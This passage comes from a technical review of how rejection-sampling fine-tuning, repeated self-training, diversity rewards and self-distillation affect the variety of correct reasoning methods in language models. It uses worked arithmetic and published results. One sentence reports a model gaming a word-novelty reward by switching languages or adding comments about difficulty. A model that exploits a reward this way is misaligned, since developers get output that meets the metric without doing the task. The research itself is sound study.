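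Smoothing may be too weak for long answers. The human and model-written Python functions in the first section differed in probability by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰. Even with β = 0.25, the more probable function would get about 150,000 times as much weight as the other. The programs in this experiment were short, so their probabilities probably differed by less, but the same effect could help explain why smoothing came second.

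The equal-weight loss adds up the losses of all stored solutions, so a question with three solutions has three times the total weight of a question with one. Under the marginal likelihood, each question's weights sum to one. The two losses therefore differ in how they weight questions as well as solutions, which may also have contributed to the result.

The improvement in pass@100 was partly due to when it was measured. Ni and colleagues took every score at the point in training where pass@1 was highest. By then, training on human solutions alone had raised pass@100 to an early peak and then lowered it. The buffer slowed the decline but didn't raise the peak, presumably because few extra solutions had been found that early. A developer who cared only about pass@100 could have stopped training on human solutions early instead.

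Most of the new solutions were also small changes, such as swapping the two sides of an addition. A few used different steps. In one question, a bicycle needs 10 millilitres of oil for each of its two wheels and 5 for the rest. The human program calculates the total as 10 × 2 + 5, while the model's calculates it as 10 + 5 + 10.

Another printed example shows the risk of weighting every accepted answer equally. The question is how many cars drive down a quiet street in a week, and the answer is 97. The model's program gets 97 by subtracting 28 from 25 and adding 100, but the 100 comes from a percentage, not a count of cars. The program is right only by accident, though Ni and colleagues present it as a very different path to the answer. They checked the stored solutions to 100 questions and found ones that were right by accident for only three, so such cases seem to have been rare in this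 dataset.

### Merging copies and capping answers

Most RFT pipelines use plain SFT and weight the answers by choosing which ones to keep. If 100 samples for the invented question include 30 correct answers by method A, 15 by B and 5 by C, keeping all 50 gives the methods weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Keeping one answer per method gives each a third, which is a simple way to weight them equally because the loss function stays the same.

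Merging also gives D more weight in the few batches where it appears. A batch of 100 samples has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing D, and when it does, D gets a quarter of the weight. Over many questions like this one, D's average weight is about 2.4 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent without merging.

A method's weight depends on the rule for merging answers. Yuan and colleagues merged answers that had the same list of equations, so a method that can be written as several different lists is kept several times. In their babysitting example, three of the five kept solutions convert the time to a fraction of an hour and two work out the pay per minute. The first method gets 60 per cent of the weight because its arithmetic can be arranged in more ways. As the previous section showed, merging also gives more weight to flawed answers that pass the check.

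A developer can also cap the number of answers kept per question, as Singh and colleagues did with a limit of ten. If the ten are chosen at random from the correct answers, A, B and C keep their proportions on average, but rare methods drop out more often. With 32 sampled answers to the invented question, C appears in 80 per cent of batches before a random cap of ten and in only 64 per cent after it. Merging copies before applying the cap avoids this loss.

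### Weighting questions by difficulty

A developer can divide each answer's weight by the number of correct answers to its question instead of using a cap. Every question the model solved at least once then has the same total weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in online training by averaging over only the successful samples, rather than over all samples as the standard method does.

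*RL2ML* (2026) sets out the difference. If p is the model's success rate on a question, ordinary reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p, and maximum likelihood follows the gradient of log p, which is 1/p times as large. Raising the success rate by one percentage point counts nine times as much on a question with a 10 per cent success rate as on one with 90 per cent. The gradient can also be written as a sum over pass@k:

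$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Maximum likelihood therefore gives credit for improvement at every number of attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, pass@1.

With N samples per question, the sum stops at k = N, which lowers the weight of the hardest questions most. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, the full formula gives that question a weight of 1,000. With 32 samples, its average weight is only about 32, because most batches contain no correct answer to learn from. *SERA* (2026) tries to correct this by using past success rates to decide how many samples each question gets. It reports better coverage with repeated attempts on mazes and mathematics problems.

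Some self-training methods also vary the number of samples by difficulty. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rejection sampling that returns to the harder problems with more attempts each time, for example 2, then 10, then 100. In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, *HS-STaR* (2025) found that extra samples were most useful on questions at the edge of the model's ability. But the comparison used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, because DPO had worked better than RFT. The finding may not carry over to training on correct answers alone.

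Changing a question's weight multiplies the weight of all its answers by the same number, so A still has twice the weight of B. Moving samples to harder questions can even reduce the variety of answers to easier ones. If the developer drew only two samples for the invented question before moving on, the chance of finding C would be about 10 per cent.

### Keeping the model's ratios or evening them out

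Kruszewski and colleagues argue for keeping the ratios because the trained model then differs from the original only where it has to. Lochab and colleagues argue for an even split, which protects best against the loss of a method. If a new version of the problem made method A unusable, a model with the filtered probabilities would still be right 40 per cent of the time, and one that split its answers evenly would be right 75 per cent of the time, assuming neither switches to another method.

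Gai and colleagues propose an intermediate approach: the more probable a correct answer was under the original model, the more they reduce its reward. This raises the probabilities of the correct answers to a power below one, as Guu and colleagues' smoothing does to the weights. They also found that a bonus for spreading probability over all answers helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of competition problems with fewer solutions. Since that bonus also rewarded spreading probability over wrong answers, the loss on MATH500 isn't evidence against evening out the probabilities of the correct ones.

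Splitting weight evenly among methods requires knowing which answers use the same method. In Lochab and colleagues' theory, each item is a group of solutions that share a strategy, but datasets seldom group solutions this way. If every rewording counted as a separate item, the method with the most wordings would get the most weight.

Equal weighting can also teach a model to choose a method that it can't yet carry out reliably. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the model completes method D correctly only one time in ten. If training taught it to start each of the four methods a quarter of the time, its accuracy would be 77.5 per cent even if it never failed with the other three. Training on correct examples of D should also improve the model's execution, so the actual loss of accuracy would probably be smaller.

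## What repeated rounds do to rare correct answers

In the ideal case of unlimited samples at temperature 1, a perfect verifier and an exact fit, repeating the loop doesn't make rare correct answers rarer. After the first round, the model answers the invented question with method A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent, C 9.8 per cent and D 0.2 per cent, as before. From the second round on, every sample is correct, so the verifier removes nothing and training on the samples leaves these percentages unchanged.

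Small departures from the ideal can add up over repeated rounds. A verifier that rejects 40 per cent of the correct answers using method C cuts C's share to 6.1 per cent in the first round, 3.8 in the second and 2.3 in the third. Low temperatures and small batches have similar cumulative effects, even with a perfect verifier.

### Low temperatures

Sampling below temperature 1 favours likely answers, and training on the samples builds that preference into the model. Suppose that temperature acts on whole answers, as in the earlier example. It then raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the next model fits the correct samples exactly, the following round raises their probabilities to the same power again. After r rounds, the ratio between two correct answers is

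$$\text{ratio}_r = (\text{ratio}_0)^{1/T^r}$$

At a temperature of 0.7, the four methods change as follows.

| Share of correct answers | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69.1% | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.7% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| C | 9.8% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| D | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.0007% | 0.000005% |
| Ratio of A to B | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 7.5 |

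Real sampling programs apply the temperature to one token at a time, which only approximates sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose there are three possible answers and two possible opening tokens. One opening has probability 0.6 and leads to two answers, each with an overall probability of 0.3. The other has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer, which is therefore the most likely of the three. At temperature 0.7, sharpening whole answers would raise that answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.43, but sharpening token by token lowers it to 0.36 because its opening is the less likely one.

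Many developers also exclude the least likely tokens when sampling, as Singh and colleagues did by drawing only from the 40 most likely. A method that depends on an excluded token will never appear, however many samples the developer draws.

Greedy decoding, which STaR used, is the extreme case because it produces only one answer per problem. If that answer is right, a model that fits it exactly will give it a probability of one and every other method zero after a single round. Sampling at temperatures above 1 makes the methods' probabilities more even, but also produces more wrong answers.

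### Small batches

Even at temperature 1, a small batch can miss a method by chance. Suppose the developer keeps n correct answers to each question, chosen at random, and refits the model to them exactly. Each method's expected share stays the same, because a random sample matches the model's proportions on average. But any method missing from the batch gets a probability of zero and can't appear in later rounds.

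The variety that remains can be measured by the chance that two answers drawn from the model use different methods. For the invented question, this starts at 54 per cent. After refitting, both draws come from the n kept answers. They land on the same kept answer with probability 1/n, and then they must agree. Otherwise they land on two separate answers, which differ as often as two draws from the previous model did. On average, each round therefore multiplies the chance of a difference by

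$$1-\frac{1}{n}$$

With ten kept answers, it falls from 54 to 39 per cent after three rounds, which is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of its starting value. The next table gives the chance that each method has disappeared.

| Method | Lost after round 1 | Lost by round 2 | Lost by round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| B | 2.8% | 10% | 18% |
| C | 36% | 51% | 60% |
| D | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

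Most of the damage to D happens in the first round. C has a fair chance of surviving each round, but the losses accumulate.

The calculation assumes that the model learns every question separately. If it learns general habits instead, chance matters much less. Suppose that all 7,500 MATH training questions allowed the same four methods in the same proportions. Ten kept answers per question would make 75,000 examples, of which about 7,350 would use C and 150 would use D. Most questions would have no example of D, but the model could still learn D from the questions that did. A real network probably falls between these two cases. Its training also stops before the probability of missing answers reaches zero, so a lost method can sometimes return.

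### Restarting, keeping old answers and adding human ones

Restarting from the base weights helps only when training stops before the model fits the batch exactly. Suppose each round moves the model halfway from its starting point to the batch's distribution, and C is missing from three batches in a row. If the developer keeps training the latest model, C's probability halves each round, falling from 0.049 to 0.006 after three. If every round restarts from the base model, C's probability never falls below 0.0245. The next batch of 32 samples would then have a 55 per cent chance of including C, compared with 18 per cent without restarts.

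Keeping answers from earlier rounds preserves every method found so far. Polu and colleagues did this with proofs, and Ni and colleagues did it with a buffer of programs. Suppose the developer adds ten answers per round to a growing pool and refits the model to the whole pool. After three rounds, the chance that two draws differ is 87 per cent of its starting value, instead of 73, and on average it never falls below 84 per cent. Each new batch is a smaller fraction of the pool, so chance variation matters less each round. However, the training set keeps growing, and any flawed answers that passed the check stay in the pool.

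Human answers protect only the methods that people demonstrated. Adding the one demonstration to every batch of ten guarantees that B survives, but it doesn't protect C or D. It also shifts the model towards B, whose expected share rises from 30 to 47 per cent in three rounds if the developer keeps fitting the latest model's samples plus that demonstration exactly. Human answers that use several methods would avoid much of this problem, but the procedure is meant to make up for a lack of them.

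### Diversity measured over several rounds

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, measured the diversity of a model's answers after each round of self-training. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human solutions. In every later round, they sampled 50 answers per question from the latest model at temperature 0.75 and continued training on the correct ones. They also tested DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a version that alternated between the two methods.

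Accuracy rose for about four or five rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly. Meanwhile, the answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. This happened with all three training methods and among both correct and incorrect answers.

One of Wu and colleagues' measures, the proportion of equations that were unique, exaggerates the loss for correct answers. If a model writes 10 correct answers with 5 different equations in one round and 40 correct answers with 8 in a later one, the proportion falls from 50 to 20 per cent although the model has found more equations. But this can't explain the decline among incorrect answers, because they become fewer as accuracy rises. The low temperature is a more likely contributor, and the sampling program also excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up 5 per cent of the probability.

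Wu and colleagues then looked at the test questions that a later model answered correctly with greedy decoding but the first-round model did not. Given up to 64 samples, the first-round model solved nearly all of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from making answers the model could already produce more likely. (On their multiple-choice test, random guessing would also do well with 64 attempts, but the result was similar for mathematics and code.)

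Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, found a similar decline when sampling at temperature 1, so temperature can't be the cause there. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds, drawing 32 samples per question. Their method, online RFT, uses short rounds and always continues from the latest model. When the verifier checked only the final answer, the proportion of unique equations among correct answers fell sharply.

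The decline stopped when Zeng and colleagues added a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. This is the clearest case here of repeated self-training without narrowing. They suggest that checking only final answers tends to select similar lines of reasoning, while step scores select a wider range of good ones, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Because they added the step score to the result of the answer check, a solution with a wrong final answer could still enter the training set if its steps scored well.

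Their test results on MATH give a less simple picture than the equation measure does.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | At least four unique correct answers in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| ReST-EM, answer check | 22.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
| Online RFT, answer check | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Online RFT, answer check and step scores | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
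| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

Online RFT with only an answer check solved fewer problems than SFT in 32 attempts, but it found at least four unique correct answers for more problems. It seems to have lost some rare successes on hard problems while producing more correct answers to problems it could already solve. Some of the unique answers may be rewordings rather than different methods.

B-STaR adjusts the sampling before each round by testing several temperatures and step-score thresholds on 600 training questions. It favors settings that keep enough unique correct answers per question and few wrong ones. The selected temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth, then stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. The extra sampling takes little compute, but the method also needs a process reward model.

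In the idealised calculation, this schedule wouldn't preserve the ratio of A to B. After nine rounds, A would be 4.3 times as likely as B, compared with twice as likely at a constant temperature of 1. B-STaR's advantage therefore probably comes from something else, such as cleaner training data while the model is weak and a wider search once it is stronger.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked the diversity of a model's solutions during a single SFT run. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on a fixed set of mathematics solutions and drew 100 solutions to each GSM8K test question from every copy saved along the way. As training went on, the solutions became more alike in their final answers, meaning and sequences of arithmetic operations. This wasn't self-training, so the result shows that repeated fitting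 can narrow a model even when the dataset doesn't change.

Averaging the parameters of a late copy with those of an early one recovered most of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. The method needs only a saved copy and no further training. Like a restart, it moves the model back towards an earlier state, but it keeps much of what the model has learned. With a seven-billion-parameter model and a broader dataset, pass@k didn't fall during SFT, although its growth slowed.

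*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes self-training on competitive programming in which performance rises and then collapses, even though the dataset and objective stay the same. The collapse is a loss of ability, which can have causes other than a loss of solution methods.

### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

Developers can also reward rare correct answers more than common ones. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tested this on Lean proofs, where the verifier accepts very few wrong answers. They used GRPO, which scores each sample against its batch average. Ordinary GRPO improved results for up to 16 attempts per theorem, but with several hundred attempts the model did worse than before training. Training had almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs.

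Their method ranks the G samples for each theorem by the model's own probability, with rank 0 for the most likely. The reward for a correct sample is

$$r_i = 1-0.25\times\frac{G-\text{rank}_i}{G}$$

and a wrong sample still gets zero. With 32 samples, the most likely one earns 0.75 if correct and the least likely 0.99.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that compares the samples with each other instead. It multiplies each sample's reward by the share of the other samples that differ from it in meaning, so a correct answer earns less if the batch contains many similar ones.

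The next table applies both rewards to two possible batches for the invented question. The first has 10 answers by method A, 5 by B, 1 by C and 16 different wrong answers. The second, from later in training, has 26 answers by A, 5 by B and 1 wrong answer.

| Batch | Method | Average reward by rank | Reward by difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half correct | A | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Half correct | B | 0.84 | 0.87 |
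| Half correct | C | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Nearly all correct | A | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Nearly all correct | B | 0.97 | 0.87 |

In the first batch, A's score still rises more than B's under both rewards, because A appears twice as often and each sample earns much more than the batch average. In the second batch, the average is higher, so the rank-based reward raises B's score 3.3 times as much as A's, and the reward for different meanings lowers A's score. Both methods therefore reduce the imbalance mainly after most answers are correct.

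He et al. observed a similar pattern. The number of unique proofs fell at first and then recovered in the version of their method that made two updates per batch, but fell steadily in the other versions they tracked. Unique proofs may still use the same method.

Over one pass through 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707, ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, and the version with two updates per batch proved 8,065. The rank-based reward improved results with many attempts but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. It takes little extra computation because it only requires ranking the samples. But the best version also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, and the second update added about 70 seconds per batch. Alone, the stronger penalty stopped results with many attempts from getting worse but hardly improved them.

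Rewarding unlikely answers could be risky with a weaker verifier, because an unlikely solution that is right by accident would get a larger reward than a common valid one.

Li and colleagues tested DARLING on competition mathematics with two Qwen3 base models. They trained on 10,000 questions and averaged the scores on four benchmarks. With the four-billion-parameter model, DARLING reached 26.9 per cent on pass@1, compared with 23.4 for ordinary GRPO, and 61.0 on pass@128, compared with 53.4. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were 1.9 and 10.2 points. The models solved many more problems, but Li and colleagues didn't count how many methods the models used for each one.

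The method depends on a classifier that determines whether two answers mean the same thing. For mathematics, Li and colleagues collected solutions from eight models, had a 70-billion-parameter model label pairs as equivalent or different, and trained a smaller model on those labels. Comparing every pair in a batch of 32 answers would take 496 judgements per question. If the classifier treated rewordings as new methods, training would reward rewording.

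A measure based on wording takes less compute, but it failed when Li and colleagues tested it. They rewarded answers for containing four-word sequences that no other sample used, and pass@1 dropped to 22.5 per cent, lower than with ordinary GRPO. The model often earned the reward by switching to another language or adding comments about the problem's difficulty.

Li and colleagues also compared the two approaches, but only on tasks without a definite right answer. On a test that counts answers with different meanings, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.28 before training. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 2.08 and He and colleagues' reward reduced it to 3.53, while DARLING increased it slightly to 5.49. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) added a similar bonus to GRPO on a task of finding paths through graphs,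 which also increased variety.

### Rewarding a group of attempts

Another option is to reward several attempts together. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) divides the samples for a question into groups of k and rewards every member of a group if at least one answer in it is correct. An incorrect answer can therefore earn a reward, so training discourages uncertain approaches less.

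Separate groups require many samples. Chen, Qin and colleagues reduced the cost by drawing overlapping groups from the same batch. With 32 samples, this gave about the same pass@k as 128 samples in separate groups, so it needed a quarter of the sampling. They also derived a formula that averages over every possible group, which removes the randomness of choosing them. If N samples include W wrong ones, the share of groups that earn the reward is

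$$1-\frac{\binom{W}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

where each bracket is the number of ways to choose k samples. With 32 samples, 16 of them wrong, and groups of four, 95 per cent of the groups earn the reward. With success this common, each correct sample gets only 23 per cent of the push it would get in ordinary training. Once fewer than four samples are wrong, every group succeeds and the question has no further effect on the model.

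Pass@k training can help rare methods indirectly. It stops reinforcing answers to a question before the model uses only A, and it gives relatively more weight to questions the model seldom solves. But it doesn't directly reward a second valid method for the same question, because a successful group gets the same reward whether it contains only A or both A and B.

Chen, Qin and colleagues applied it to models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning. On their tests, pass@k kept rising and pass@1 didn't fall. Pass@k stayed stable or rose slightly in the ordinary training they used for comparison, so ordinary training doesn't always lower it.

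The researchers tested all three rewards mainly in online reinforcement learning. In RFT, a developer could use the first two as weights on the kept answers. If 10 kept answers use method A, 5 use B and 1 uses C, plain RFT gives the methods weights of 63, 31 and 6 per cent. Weighting each answer by the share of the other kept answers that use a different method would change this to 46, 42 and 12 per cent. The reward from He and colleagues would hardly change the weights, raising C from 6.3 to 6.7 per cent. These figures are only arithmetic, and a training run might turn out differently. Neither reward would help method D, which is missing from this batch.

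## Self-distillation: learning from oneself with a correct answer in view

RFT accepts or rejects a whole answer, whereas self-distillation sets a separate target at each token, and the model computes these targets itself.

Self-distillation relies on a language model usually doing better on a question when its prompt already contains a correct solution. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and extra information, such as a correct solution, while the student's contains only the question. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to respond like the teacher even though its own prompt lacks the solution.

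### One model in two roles

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The student writes several answers to a question and a verifier checks them. For a failed attempt, the teacher's prompt includes a correct attempt from the same batch, or an error message if there is no correct one. For a successful attempt, the prompt includes that attempt. The teacher computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in the student's attempt, without writing an answer of its own.

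In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function returning the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that n should be left out. With this feedback in its prompt, the same model gave a lower probability to the part of its code that included n and left the probabilities of most other tokens unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that the student (the model without the feedback) gave the faulty token a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.1, and the teacher (the model with the feedback) gave them 0.1 and 0.8. One common loss changes each token's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the faulty token's score would fall by 0.7 units and the right one's would rise by 0.7, whereas RFT would have discarded the whole attempt.

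Hübotter and colleagues also tested a method close to RFT. They had the teacher write full answers and fine-tuned the student on the correct ones. On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, this scored 42.7 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO and 48.8 for SDPO. Although half of the unit tests were hidden during training, the models were trained and tested on the same problems, so the scores give little evidence of how well the methods would do on new ones.

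SDPO can also learn from error messages before it has found any correct answer, whereas RFT has to sample a rare answer before it can learn from it. On problems that the original model had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving in 64 attempts, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of a solution.

Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), instead puts a human demonstration into the teacher's prompt, so it needs no verifier. The prompt presents the demonstration as an example and asks the model for its own response. On a task of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a Kullback–Leibler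 divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT.

SDFT trains on the student's own answers, so if the student answers the invented question with method A, its training targets are computed on that answer even if the demonstration uses method B. Whether training makes A more or less likely depends on how having B in the prompt changes the teacher's probabilities for A.

### Forward and reverse divergence

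In both methods, the loss measures how far the student is from the teacher using a form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With the teacher as the target, the forward version heavily penalises a student that gives very low probability to outputs the teacher makes likely, and the reverse version penalises one that often produces outputs the teacher makes unlikely.

Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens probabilities of 0.59 and 0.40 and a bad token 0.01. Two imperfect students might compare as follows.

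| Student | First good token | Second good token | Bad token | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The forward divergence is lower for the broad student, despite its mistakes, while the reverse divergence is lower for the narrow student, which now assigns almost no probability to the second good token. Both divergences would be zero for a student that copied the teacher exactly.

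SDPO and SDFT both start from the reverse KL divergence in theory. But Hübotter and colleagues trained SDPO with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between reverse and forward KL, because it was more stable. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best SDFT results with forward KL.

Training with the reverse divergence can narrow a student's range of solutions even when the teacher has no solution in its prompt. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, used a separate teacher already trained with reinforcement learning, and estimated the divergence from one sampled token per position. On the 2025 AIME, a four-billion-parameter student nearly matched the teacher on pass@1 (51.8 against 53.5 per cent) but fell further behind on pass@16 (65.7 against 73.3 per cent). Much of the narrowing came from updates on tokens where teacher and student already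 agreed, which each had a tiny effect but were very numerous. Weakening these updates raised the student's pass@16 to 70.0 per cent.

### What the shown answer does to the other correct ones

Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that self-distillation has a further bias, which would remain even if the student learned perfectly. They compare the best possible student with the best possible result of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. That method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀, where the penalty is a reverse KL divergence multiplied by a strength β_RL. Its optimum is

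$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta_{\text{RL}}}\right)$$

where R is the reward. All correct answers have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies them all by the same number and their ratios stay as they were, as they do under ideal filtering. With a reward of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.25, each correct answer's weight grows about 55-fold relative to the wrong ones.

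For self-distillation, the analysis takes the original model as the teacher and shows it a correct answer c drawn at random. The student minimises its average reverse divergence from this teacher, plus an optional penalty of strength β for leaving the original model. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{SD}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{S(y)/(1+\beta)}, \qquad S(y) = \sum_c P(c)\,\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

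P(c) is the chance that the teacher's prompt contains c, so S(y) is an average over the answers the teacher might see. The difference in brackets, called the pointwise conditional mutual information, is positive if c makes y more likely and negative if c makes y less likely.

The reward doesn't appear in this formula. The verifier determines which answers can appear in the teacher's prompt, but a candidate gains according to how much those answers raise its probability. Two correct answers keep their original ratio only if the shown answers raise their probabilities by the same factor on average. A common method has an advantage because the shown answer is more likely to use it.

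For the invented question, suppose that showing the model an answer makes that answer's method four times as likely relative to the other correct methods, and makes wrong answers one-tenth as likely relative to those other methods. If the examples are the model's own correct answers, 60 per cent of them use A, 30 per cent B, 9.8 per cent C and 0.2 per cent D. With β at zero, A's weight is multiplied by 4^0.6, or 2.30, B's by 4^0.3, or 1.52, C's by 1.15 and D's by almost exactly 1.

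| | Original model | Reinforcement learning, β_RL = 0.25 | Self-distillation, reverse KL | Self-distillation, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.589 | 0.673 | 0.630 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.295 | 0.222 | 0.264 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| All wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Ratio of A to B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Ratio of A to D | 300 | 300 | 687 | 725 |

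The last column isn't part of Nicolicioiu and colleagues' analysis. If the student minimises the forward divergence instead, its optimum is the plain average of the teacher's distributions over all the shown answers. B does better than under the reverse divergence, but D does slightly worse, so changing the direction of the divergence doesn't remove the bias in this example. Robert and Qader (2026) reach a similar view from published experiments in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation for mathematics. They note that one of the founding methods uses the forward divergence and still narrows the range of reasoning, so they look for the cause in what the teacher's prompt contains.

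With β = 1, the penalty for moving away from the original model improves the ratio of A to B from 3.0 to 2.5 but raises the share of wrong answers from 5 to 19 per cent.

The bias also grows with each round if the student's new answers become the next examples and the updated model becomes the teacher. Repeating the reverse calculation three times gives A 93 per cent of the correct answers, B 6 per cent, C 1 per cent and D 0.02 per cent. Ideal filtering would have left their shares unchanged.

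### A simulation and a path-finding task

Nicolicioiu and colleagues first tested the prediction in a simulation with 100 possible actions in four groups of 25. Two groups earned a reward, and the starting model slightly favoured one of them. GRPO kept both rewarded groups whenever it included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Self-distillation ended up using only the favoured group at every penalty strength they tried. The simulated teacher was designed to raise the probability of actions close to the one it was shown, so the simulation confirms the effect of such a preference but can't show that language models have it.

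The second test gave Qwen3-1.7B a text description of a graph. Four chains of nodes led out from a start node, each made up of one kind of thing, such as birds or fruit. Two of the chains ended at a node with the target's name, and the model had to write out a path to it. Some training routes had 11 nodes and others 15, so a model could do well by learning only the easy ones. Different methods were easy to count, unlike in mathematics, because a path through birds is clearly different from a path through fruit.

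Self-distillation had the best single-attempt score (pass@1) of the methods tested on larger graphs, where every path had 20 nodes. But further attempts hardly raised its score, and across 64 attempts its paths used the fewest kinds of node. It failed almost completely on a set of harder graphs, in which a missing edge blocked the routes to one of the two targets. GRPO's paths also had fairly low variety, and GRPO improved a lot with the bonus for unusual paths described in the previous section.

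This is the most direct evidence in this literature that self-distillation loses valid methods, because the researchers could count the routes. But the task is artificial, and they designed its training set to make some valid routes harder than others.

### Science questions

The third test used multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. These are averages over the four subjects.

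| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation, one shown answer | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation, three shown answers | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation, one shown answer | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation, three shown answers | 68.7% | 75.3% |

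In the version with three shown answers, each answer went to a separate copy of the teacher, and training averaged the losses. This didn't restore pass@16.

The results differ widely between subjects. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and one shown answer, self-distillation at pass@16 was 24.5 points behind GRPO on biology but 4.5 points ahead on materials science. For both models, biology and physics account for most of the average gap.

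Pass@16 is also a doubtful measure on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing finds the right one within 16 attempts 99 per cent of the time. A model that guesses when unsure can therefore have a higher pass@16 than one that keeps choosing the same wrong option, even if it knows no more methods. The science results show that self-distilled models repeat themselves more than models trained with GRPO, but the graph task is better evidence about methods.

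In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, SDFT beat both the original model and SFT at every number of attempts up to 128. They take this as a sign that the model had learned new skills, rather than just concentrating its probability on answers it could already produce. They didn't compare SDFT with reinforcement learning, so self-distillation could easily preserve more than SFT but less than GRPO. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives theoretical support for the advantage over SFT. It treats reasoning as a path through a graph and proves that SFT on a new task drives the probability of old correct paths towards zero when they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation lets the student keep producing correct answers to the old task.

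### Why varied examples didn't help

An obvious remedy is to show the teacher more varied answers. Robert and Qader recommend this, writing that demonstrations must be diverse as well as correct. It would work perfectly in the invented example. If each of the four methods appeared in the teacher's prompt a quarter of the time, the probability of all four would rise by the same factor, and A would stay twice as likely as B.

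Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried it on the graph task, and it failed. They collected correct paths from models trained with the diversity bonus and made several sets of examples, some much more varied than others. Students trained on any of these sets did well on ordinary graphs, but they produced paths with little variety and still did badly on the harder graphs.

So the shown answer's resemblance to a common method can't be the whole explanation. Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest that the teacher also gives some next tokens higher probability whatever its prompt contains, because it shares the student's tendencies. It also scores each token without access to the rest of the student's answer. An unusual first step may score poorly even when it leads to a correct solution that resembles the shown one.

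Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their analysis. It assumes that the teacher remains the original model, but in their experiments the teacher slowly followed the student. It also assumes that the shown answers come from the original model, which isn't true when the student supplies them during training. They expect both differences to add to the bias.

Another difference could work the other way. SDPO's printed prompt template uses a successful attempt as its own example, so the teacher would score a correct answer by method D with D in view. Nicolicioiu and colleagues instead describe drawing the example at random from the correct answers. Using each success as its own example might protect rare methods somewhat, although failed attempts would still mostly be scored with A as the example.

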